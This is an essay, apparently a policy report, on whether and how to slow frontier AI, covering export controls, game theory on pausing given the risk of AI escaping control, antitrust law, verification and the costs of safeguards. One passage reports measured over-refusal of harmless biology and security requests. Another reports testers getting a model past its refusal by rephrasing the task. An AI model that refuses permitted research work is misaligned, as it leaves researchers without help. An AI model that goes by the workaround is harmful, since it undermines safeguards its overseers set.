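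The other kind of slowdown lets companies keep building but makes them hold each model back longer for testing. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies delay every release by six months. Chinese companies then start learning from each model six months later, and the gap between the best models in each country may hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, it might even widen.

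This is probably too favorable, since a later release would leave several of the channels in the table open. A later release also protects the lead because it doesn't slow American capabilities, so the danger inside the companies from a model that escapes control would arrive just as soon.

A release delay could do more to limit misuse. 80,000 Hours expects any worrying abilities in the strongest American models to appear in Chinese models about six months later, often with public weights. If that is right, an American slowdown also delays less careful developers from getting those abilities. The objection to slowing down assumes that careless developers progress independently, but for now many of them depend partly on the leader's progress.

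### Cutting off distillation

American companies have begun to block distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba alone accounted for more than 151 million exchanges with Claude over about three months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these steps have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

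Those measures have gaps. When a model writes software for a customer, the customer still sees the code and the actions and can test whether they work. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Moonshot has also started to distill models from Google and Meta, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times).

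Anyone who wants both to block distillation and to slow down faces a trade-off. Blocking distillation widens the American lead, which makes a slowdown safer, but it also forces Chinese companies to develop their own methods. Hindustan Times compares Chinese AI to a water-skier, who can't overtake the boat while holding the rope. A company that no longer copies the leader could overtake it, and has no reason to slow down when the leader does.

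### Export controls as an imposed slowdown

The United States already slows Chinese AI by restricting the sale of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The older rules left a large gap because Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented servers there, and planned to take it home.

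Since November 19, anyone supplying Chinese companies with more than roughly 750 H100s' worth of computing power from an overseas data center has needed an American license. Some operators already doing so have until February 17, 2027, to get one, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The early evidence comes mostly from companies' expectations:

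- Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects 12 months or more if it loses all overseas compute, which could push Kimi K4 to the middle of 2027.
- Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. Measures against distillation have already delayed it, and the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
- Tencent's president told analysts that training of its models would slow.

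The figures for Moonshot and Z.ai come from unnamed people, and the Moonshot figure assumes a complete cutoff. Chan told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect the later stages of training, so they delay updates in the near term, while limits on rented chips affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

The loss may be smaller for China as a whole than for Moonshot. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips supply nearly a quarter of Chinese AI compute and smuggled ones another fifth, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. At a little over three months of delay per halving of compute, losing all the rented chips would set China back somewhat more than a month, and losing the smuggled ones too would set it back nearly three months. The effect would differ widely between companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance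 are believed to have big stockpiles, while Moonshot and other small companies have few alternatives and need new models to attract investors, which gives them little reason to spend scarce compute on safety tests.

Enforcement has worked before. According to 80,000 Hours, Malaysia began to require export permits after Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* notes that earlier controls did not stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. Middlemen may now lease chips in Japan or Kazakhstan. The bank UBS expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% last year. Even at that share, China could have far fewer processors than it wants.

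Export controls on chips sold to a rival don't slow the development of the world's most advanced models. American customers are short of chips and will buy the ones China can't, so the controls may even speed up that development. The controls make AI safer only if American developers use their longer lead to proceed more carefully.

It isn't clear that a country with a lead would use it to slow down. Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow by no more than their lead. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that people fear China for strengths that matter little for frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. If the United States treats every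 Chinese strength as a reason to hurry, it will never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

### When a government would rather pause

All this assumes that a rival will race if it can. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to ask when a self-interested country would pause instead. Two of the seven researchers list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence.

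In one model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a country's chance of building superintelligence first, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control. A country that wins after pausing always keeps control. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the other country gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries get −C.

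When its rival pauses, a country does better to pause too if

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

When its rival races, the country should still pause if

C ≥ ((1 − r) × W / r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Here r is the 15% risk, q is the chance that the country would lose if both made the same choice, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

Take two equal rivals (q = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.2. A country should pause alongside a pausing rival if C is above about 0.76, and should pause even against a racing rival if C is above about 2.16. Between those values, each side's best choice depends on the other's. With C = 1.5, a country can expect these payoffs:

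| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Country races | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Both countries do best if both pause, but a country that expects the other to race should race too. Each therefore has reason to pause if it is confident enough that the other will, which makes verification valuable. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where a country would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

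The result changes when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both countries made the same choice. It should then pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 0.70, while the follower joins the pause only once C exceeds about 1.57. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which is what opponents of a slowdown fear. The follower's chance of winning rises from 27% to 44%, but the chance that anyone loses control falls from 15% to about 7%, because the leader, which is being careful, still wins more than half the time.

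The thresholds look low, since most people would consider human extinction far more than twice as bad as losing a race. They are low largely because the assumed risk from racing is 15%. If racing gave the same advantage at a risk of 1%, two equal rivals would need C above about 25 before they paused together. Governments disagree about that probability at least as much as about how bad a catastrophe would be, and Trump has called the companies' warnings a hoax. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that perceived danger is rising, though most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024.

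The model also assumes that if both countries pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely. A halt with no end date would offer neither country that prize. The model covers only two countries and leaves out repeated moves. Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more countries.

Slowing down in small, repeated steps could help, because a country loses little if its rival cheats during one short step. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that companies lengthen the minimum gap between their frontier releases by two weeks after each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Everyone can see when a company releases a model, so if one defects, the others can shorten their gaps in response. But companies could keep training at full speed between releases.

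### How restraint can backfire

Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow down but lists several ways using it could make things worse. A country could unwisely let authoritarian governments gain on it. An international agreement could concentrate power, particularly if it provides for safety research and approving new models. Governments can't easily judge one another's models without seeing the algorithms, and sharing those would push development toward a single joint project. A badly designed limit might provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.

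In his September essay, Amodei paired a slowdown with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The controls that would give the United States room to slow alone may therefore make it harder to persuade China to slow as well.

Carlsmith shares the AI Futures Project's worry that better algorithms make hidden chips more powerful, and stresses that algorithm research is much harder to monitor than chips. An agreement that was safe at first could therefore become dangerous even if no one added a chip, and the country that kept its promises would have the least warning.

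## Which measures can be adopted and enforced

Any limit on AI development needs someone with the legal power to impose it, enough support to last, and a way for outsiders to check compliance. A company can adopt a measure on its own, but it can drop the measure just as easily. Slowing every company requires either an agreement among them, which may be illegal, or a law that the US president opposes.

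| Measure | Legal authority in the United States | Politics in December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests, evaluators, disclosure | Companies can act alone; some states require disclosure | Wide support; the White House has a voluntary version | Published reports, and whatever evaluators may see |
| Agreement among companies to slow down | Doubtful under antitrust law | Several company heads are in favor, the president against | Little without people inside the companies |
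| Compute shares, or a wait before new models do research | Probably needs a new law | No majority large enough to overcome a veto | Total compute fairly well, its purpose poorly |
| Power to block dangerous models | Needs a new law | The same | Models that developers disclose |
| International halt | Needs a treaty and national laws | Neither Washington nor Beijing supports one | Large clusters and chip factories |
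| Moratorium on new data centers | Many local governments already have it | Popular in many places | Nearly everything, since buildings are hard to hide |

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se and refuse to hear any justification for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause is, in form, a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court could therefore rule a pause illegal without considering whether AI is dangerous.

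Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The court refused to consider this, because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI differently, since most of the people at risk have no dealings with the companies. But the companies would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even when the federal government chooses not to.

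The antitrust risk depends on how binding the pause is. In the scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, a company that pauses only because of public pressure faces little risk, because it has agreed to nothing. A formal agreement carries the most risk. A shared auditor that contracts with each company separately is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Felstead points out that notification, verification and penalties for leaving would make a pause effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

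Existing antitrust exemptions protect joint research much better than joint restraint. The law firm Holland & Knight finds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. The act requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition, and it limits damages to actual losses if the members notify the government. Companies could use it to study alignment together, but it excludes most agreements that restrict what members research on their own, as a pacing agreement would. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds them all, because courts generally protect joint appeals to government. A company can admit outside evaluators without any agreement with a competitor.

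A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem, because developers would not be conspiring if they obeyed an order from Congress to stop at a given capability threshold. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Without a statute, they could issue new guidance on when a pause should be judged under the rule of reason, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

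On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies formed an illegal agreement, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to their doing so together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Public statements of support for an essay seem weak evidence of an agreement, particularly as none of them set a limit. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling was procedural.

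Two weeks before the suit, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for an immediate "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and third parties would verify. This is almost exactly what the plaintiffs object to. The sponsors, from New York, Illinois and California, wanted the framework because AI is moving faster than governments can act. Their request makes an agreement easier for the companies to defend politically, but it doesn't protect them from legal liability.

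### Whether pacing protects incumbents

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the companies want the antitrust exemption for profit. In a post quoted by Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), he told them to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Townhall argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a startup can't, and that a new agency would take its experts from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund. The suspicion extends beyond the right. Hanley and Rao (2026), in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request for an exemption a ruse.

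A post on X defending Anthropic's position, archived by The Code, replies that the company has supported exempting small developers and testing frontier models more strictly than others. Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow the development of only the very best models. Challengers, including those that publish their models' weights, could keep catching up, which would hurt the frontier companies' business.

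The reply is convincing about challengers, at least until they reach the frontier and come under the same limit, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of forming a cartel. Customers would still wait longer for better models, and the leading companies might save much of what they now spend on outrunning one another. A slowdown could therefore shrink their lead and still raise their profits. This is a good reason for a public body to set the pace instead of the companies, and one can accept it and still think the pace should be slower. Karpf makes a similar point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

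Townhall also complained that Amodei's September essay left out product liability, which costs a company more when its product does more harm. His November principles partly address this complaint. Under them, a company that followed every AI rule would still be liable for harm caused by its own negligence, and states could go beyond the federal minimum in many areas, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

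Letting a company choose its own evaluator is harder to defend. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR's terms at Anthropic allow it to publish criticism, but Anthropic still chose METR. A government could remove this problem and keep outside evaluation by licensing evaluators and assigning them to companies.

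### The White House accord

The Trump administration has accepted safety checks but rejected a slowdown. In June 2026 the president ordered three agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary process for developers to consult the government, according to the law firm McDermott. When AI companies asked for a slower pace of AI development in September, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto.

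Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, on September 29, Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's new name for AI. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed it. It is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls on what its models can do, including safeguards against unintended hacking
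- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the findings and sees that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor to apply standards that the companies are still writing together.

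The accord has since gained deadlines. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those deadlines will make it easier to see which companies have not acted. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and neither the accord nor the deadlines limit how fast anyone trains a model.

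### What Congress could pass

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If all of them supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, the Senate procedure that lets a minority block a vote. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and covers AI policy, thinks that supporters could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but could not yet override a veto of rules strong enough to matter.

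The boldest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 4, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. It has little chance while Trump is president. 80,000 Hours expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting to Congress. Lawmakers could add funding for the government's AI testing center to a bill the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill. Committees could also require company staff to testify under oath about the models they are training, the compute they use and any test results they have withheld.

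None of these measures slows development directly, but a further suggestion could. Under it, Congress would require companies to protect their model weights from Chinese spies before training anything more powerful. This conditional halt would be justified by a worry that Republicans share, but it would end when security improved, even without progress on alignment.

In the meantime, binding rules are most likely to come from the states. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a provision to restrict state AI laws. Amodei cited that vote when he explained why Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 while still preferring a national standard.

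### What the polls ask

80,000 Hours reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development, and the share of Republicans who do is almost as high. It also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

Neither figure measures support for a pause, though people often cite such numbers that way. The first shows that most people want rules even if they slow development, and someone can hold that view and still want a better model next year. The second shows unease about speed but not what people want done about it, so it could include people who want a ban, people who want safety tests and people who are mainly worried about their jobs. Both figures are also 80,000 Hours' paraphrases, and small changes in a question's wording can shift the answers when few people have studied the subject.

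How strongly voters feel about AI also affects which measures can be adopted. 80,000 Hours guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash in November, which is high for a technology issue but still low enough for a senator to ignore. 80,000 Hours also expects that another shocking incident would make politicians far more willing to act, and that the public would then rally around "ban superintelligence" because the idea is easy to explain. Lawmakers would still have to decide which training runs to forbid, probably in a hurry.

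### Data-center moratoria

A moratorium on new data centers is the easiest limit for local politicians to adopt. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed one for a year in 2025, and Sanders called for a national one that December. Residents worry about electricity prices, water and noise, and a town can refuse a building permit without settling any argument about superintelligence. Compliance is easy to check because construction is visible from the road.

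A moratorium on new data centers is a poorly targeted way to slow frontier AI. Developers can keep training models on the chips in existing data centers, and the owners can replace those chips with faster ones. A company short of space could cut back on serving customers rather than on research, which is the opposite of what compute shares are meant to achieve. Developers turned away by one county can build in the next, or abroad, where inspectors may find the chips harder to track.

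A national moratorium would have more effect, but slowly. In Gan's scenario, development that takes 18 months with growing compute would take about 32 months if the company's compute stopped growing. A ban on new construction wouldn't stop that growth at once, because companies would still finish the sites already under way. The moratorium would therefore have the least effect in the next year or two, when Amodei and others most want to slow down. It would also hold back computing for hospitals and banks as well as frontier training.

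### Britain and China

Britain wants international rules but has not asked for a halt. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September.

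This is much less than some British politicians want. In February, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, by Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, urged Britain to lead an international moratorium, citing the country's part in treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines. The landmine treaty is a discouraging precedent because the United States, China and Russia never joined. It still reduced the use of mines elsewhere, but an AI moratorium without the United States and China would leave out nearly all frontier development. Britain could apply its own laws to Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

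China's state media have attacked Amodei's plan mainly for its terms. China Daily compared it to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, and added that a framework without China is not really global, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Objecting to exclusion does not commit Beijing to anything if it is invited in. Some practical cooperation has begun. In September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. A hotline would let each government warn the other about an accident, but it would not let either check how fast the other is advancing.

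### What inspectors can see

The chips for a frontier training run fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few big data centers. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors can count new chips at the factories more easily than they can find chips sold years ago. Satellite images, electricity records and sales documents can help inspectors even when a government keeps them out of a building, such as a military site.

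Inspectors can't tell what a data center's chips are doing just by looking at them. They need to distinguish training from inference without reading everything a company runs, and the tools for this are still mostly prototypes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes chips that would be unable to exceed a set number of operations, or would stop working unless an authority renewed their license, but says that such hardware is not ready for use. If two governments trusted none of these tools, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose all the services those chips provide.

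Inspectors can hardly detect small training runs, or training spread thinly over many sites. They are even less likely to detect an idea, such as a better training method in one researcher's notes, though governments might notice if many leading researchers disappeared into a secret program.

A finished model is also hard to track. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a dangerous model is gone, and a few chips may be enough to run a copy.

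A mild limit is not always easier to verify than a severe one. Auditors checking compute shares or a model lag must know why a company ran each job and which model did the work, while inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs mainly need to know that none took place. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it, if governments want high confidence that rivals are complying. A government content with company reports and lawsuits could manage with less monitoring, but it would know less about the violations it missed.

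### Whether governments are losing the ability to act

Barnett published that paper in August 2026 to warn that governments which decide to restrain AI later may find they no longer can. He points to four trends:

- AI chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales, so there are more for inspectors to lose track of.
- Researchers keep publishing better ways to train a model across distant sites.
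- Companies are trying to automate AI research, which would make limits on human researchers much less useful.
- Models are getting stronger, and governments can't verify the deletion of a dangerous one after it exists.

Better training methods add to all of these. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take between about 20 months and a little over six years. The window could therefore stay open long enough for ordinary diplomacy, or it could close before a treaty conference finished its work.

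Barnett thinks nobody, himself included, knows where the point of no return lies, so he concludes that governments should act early. This reasoning is sound for precautions with few downsides, but it would justify acting immediately in any year, so it isn't enough by itself to show that a halt with large downsides is due now. He mostly recommends precautions: tracking the location of new chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring tools, and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities. The United States could start on several of these without China's consent.

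One of his proposals would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies, so that the chips stay where inspectors can find them. This would make a later halt easier to enforce, but it has a drawback that critics of pacing will recognize: small developers would depend on some of their biggest competitors.

Political obstacles may be easier to reverse than technical ones. Barnett rates companies' influence and governments' refusal to accept inspection as reversible, but better training methods as almost impossible to reverse. He also expects society to become more dependent on AI, which would make restraint less popular. Since the summer, however, opinion has moved toward restraint, and 80,000 Hours expects the largest shift to follow the next disaster. If Barnett and 80,000 Hours are both right, governments will be most willing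 to stop AI when it is hardest to do so, unless they have tracked the chips beforehand.

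## What other fields lose

Limits on AI also affect people outside frontier development, such as biologists designing enzymes or banks looking for security flaws in their software. Researchers have counted how often models refuse their requests, so some of these losses are known. The losses from a halt depend mostly on what future models would have discovered, which nobody can measure.

| Measure | Who pays | What they lose | Evidence |
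|---|---|---|---|
| Capability restrictions | Biologists, chemists, security researchers | Some answers, or the best model's version of them | Measured refusal rates and test scores |
| Vetted access | Everyone outside the program, including most foreign researchers | The restricted model | The rules are public; nobody has measured the lost work |
| Safety tests before release | All users | Weeks or months with a better model | Score differences between successive models |
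| Limits on research compute, or a model lag | All users, later | Earlier arrival of stronger models | Economic models |
| Ban on research into training methods | University AI researchers | Whole research topics | The text of MIRI's draft treaty |
| Halt | Mathematicians soon, patients later | Discoveries that need stronger models | A few dated results; the rest is conjecture |

### Harmless biology requests

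Fable 5's classifiers at first blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to withhold the whole model for weeks or months while it built more precise safeguards. The August update helped people with everyday health and school questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic admits that this leaves Fable unusable for professional biology and drug development. More precise blocking is difficult because useful medicine can begin with something harmful. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

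Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured how often models refuse harmless requests. In May they gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in sets of three. Each set kept the task the same and changed the target from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous germ, and then to a toxin or a protein from one of the most dangerous organisms. The models refused 20% of the requests about human proteins, with enormous differences between them:

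| Model | Refusals, ordinary human protein | Refusals, toxin or most dangerous organism |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, but no more of the most dangerous ones, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of those. Grok's results suggest that many of these refusals of harmless requests are avoidable. Even the most dangerous requests in the table described legitimate research, so refusing all of them hinders researchers too.

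Refusal rates also varied by task. Anthropic's four models refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of harmless requests to design an enzyme. Biologists increasingly let a language model run a chain of specialized tools, and a refusal at any step stops the chain. Still, Weidener and colleagues generated their requests from templates, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how often models refuse real biology work.

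LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* uses tasks closer to real work. Its 61 routine tasks adapt analyses from published papers, and its 46 fictional tasks contain a biological hazard hidden in ordinary-looking research. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusals ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

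Most of these refusals came from the provider's automated filter, before the model had processed the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. LatchBio thinks the filters react to wording. Real papers contain words such as "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning signs. This makes the test hard for filters, which also stop people who don't disguise what they want. The test is good evidence that filters seriously hinder biologists, but it doesn't show that they do more harm than good.

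How much a refusal hurts a researcher depends on the next-best model that will help. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a general test of scientific research tasks and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. A biologist whose requests go to Opus 5 may therefore get much less capable help, though the test doesn't measure the difference in biology alone.

Vetted access is meant to close this gap. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* defines a class of requests that models should refuse from the public but answer for verified researchers. But in August, biologists and chemists had to use Opus-class models while other scientists could use Fable, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Mythos 5.1 came out in September with looser safeguards for vetted users, but only some American organizations could get it. In the forum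 post *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a Nigerian researcher describes running into AI safeguards while designing a Lassa fever vaccine at the government's request. This is one person's account, but a program limited to American organizations would not have helped that researcher.

### Computer security

Security researchers look for flaws and prove they are real, which is also how an attack begins. In June the US government placed Fable 5 under an export control. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon had found a way to make the model write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings. Willison (2026) quotes her as saying that Fable refused to review code for security issues but fixed the same code when asked. The testers then manually turned the fixes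 into scripts for testing the patches.

Anthropic tightened the safeguards, and Luta Security complains that this slowed defenders down. Luta Security quotes Anthropic as admitting that the change would "come at the cost of flagging benign requests more often" during routine coding and debugging.

In September Anthropic loosened these limits again. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, and Anthropic expects about 60% fewer interruptions per coding session. The model still hands over requests to write attacks, scan compiled programs, or do penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to try to break in. Anthropic did not say how many interruptions there had been, so the remaining burden on security researchers is unknown.

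Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives one fairly direct measurement of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general coding test, Fable scored 55.8% with the stricter safeguards and Mythos scored 60.9%. These safeguards therefore seem to lower the score by about a twelfth, probably because some tasks looked like hacking and were sent to the older Opus 4.8. Someone who works on security all day would presumably lose more.

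### AI research at universities

Anthropic expected its safeguards on requests about building frontier models to affect very little traffic, but those requests come mostly from people who study AI. Willison thinks Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

Universities would lose far more under MIRI's draft treaty. They could still train small models, but a professor who works on better training methods could be barred from researching the subject at all.

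The publication rules in the AI Futures Project's compute shares and in Plan A might help academics, who now see little of the companies' safety research or algorithms.

### If development had stopped in October 2025

The Statement on Superintelligence appeared in October 2025. Suppose governments had gone further than it asked and stopped all frontier development at the end of that month. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, would still be one of the best models in the world. Some of the scientific results of 2026 would probably be missing:

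| Result | AI used | Likely without newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Probably not |
| Security proofs for 123 software libraries, October 2026 | Claude | Some, with more human help |
| Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, November 2026 | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Almost certainly not |
| Proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | In part |
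| Protein production without living cells, at 40% lower cost | GPT-5 | Yes |

Mathematics would lose the most. Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart had stood since 1946. VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of it on the same day, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Two companies succeeding at once after decades of failure suggests that models had recently become strong enough. A proper test of this would give an October 2025 model the same problems and the same amount of compute, without the answers. If a halt delayed a proof by ten years, mathematicians would still get the theorem, but they would lose time and whatever they could have built on the result.

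Older models could probably have done some of the software verification. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs that a computer can check, such as proofs that a program cannot crash with certain memory errors. Because the checker rejects every faulty proof, a weaker model could make many more attempts, with people breaking the problem into smaller steps. That would have been slower, though perhaps still much faster than the 20 person-years experts needed to verify the seL4 operating system kernel.

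The protein result is harder to judge. In laboratory tests, nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs bound to their targets, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. But Mythos used open-source design tools, and Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier tool, BindCraft, whose success rate ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the target. An older language model with the same tools might have achieved part of the gain.

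An older model can do useful research with good equipment. GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by 40%. People only prepared ingredients and handled supplies. A halt in October 2025 would still have allowed this result, and it would almost certainly have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

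### How much existing models could still achieve

The GPT-5 laboratory supports a common argument for a halt, that people have barely begun to use the models they have. Scientific software also seems to have much room for improvement. Mythos 5.1 took days to make seven open-source biology models up to 2.5 times faster without changing their outputs. Anthropic says a team of engineers could have done the same in weeks, but that most academic laboratories can't afford one. Much of this work needs patience more than unusual intelligence, and existing models can do some of it.

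Drug discovery is a good test of the argument because the largest claims for AI concern medicine. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, says in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* that real laboratory work will remain the final test for a while. Most drugs fail in clinical trials, according to the article. Philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that AI slightly short of human level would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments have to pass trials and then reach patients around the world.

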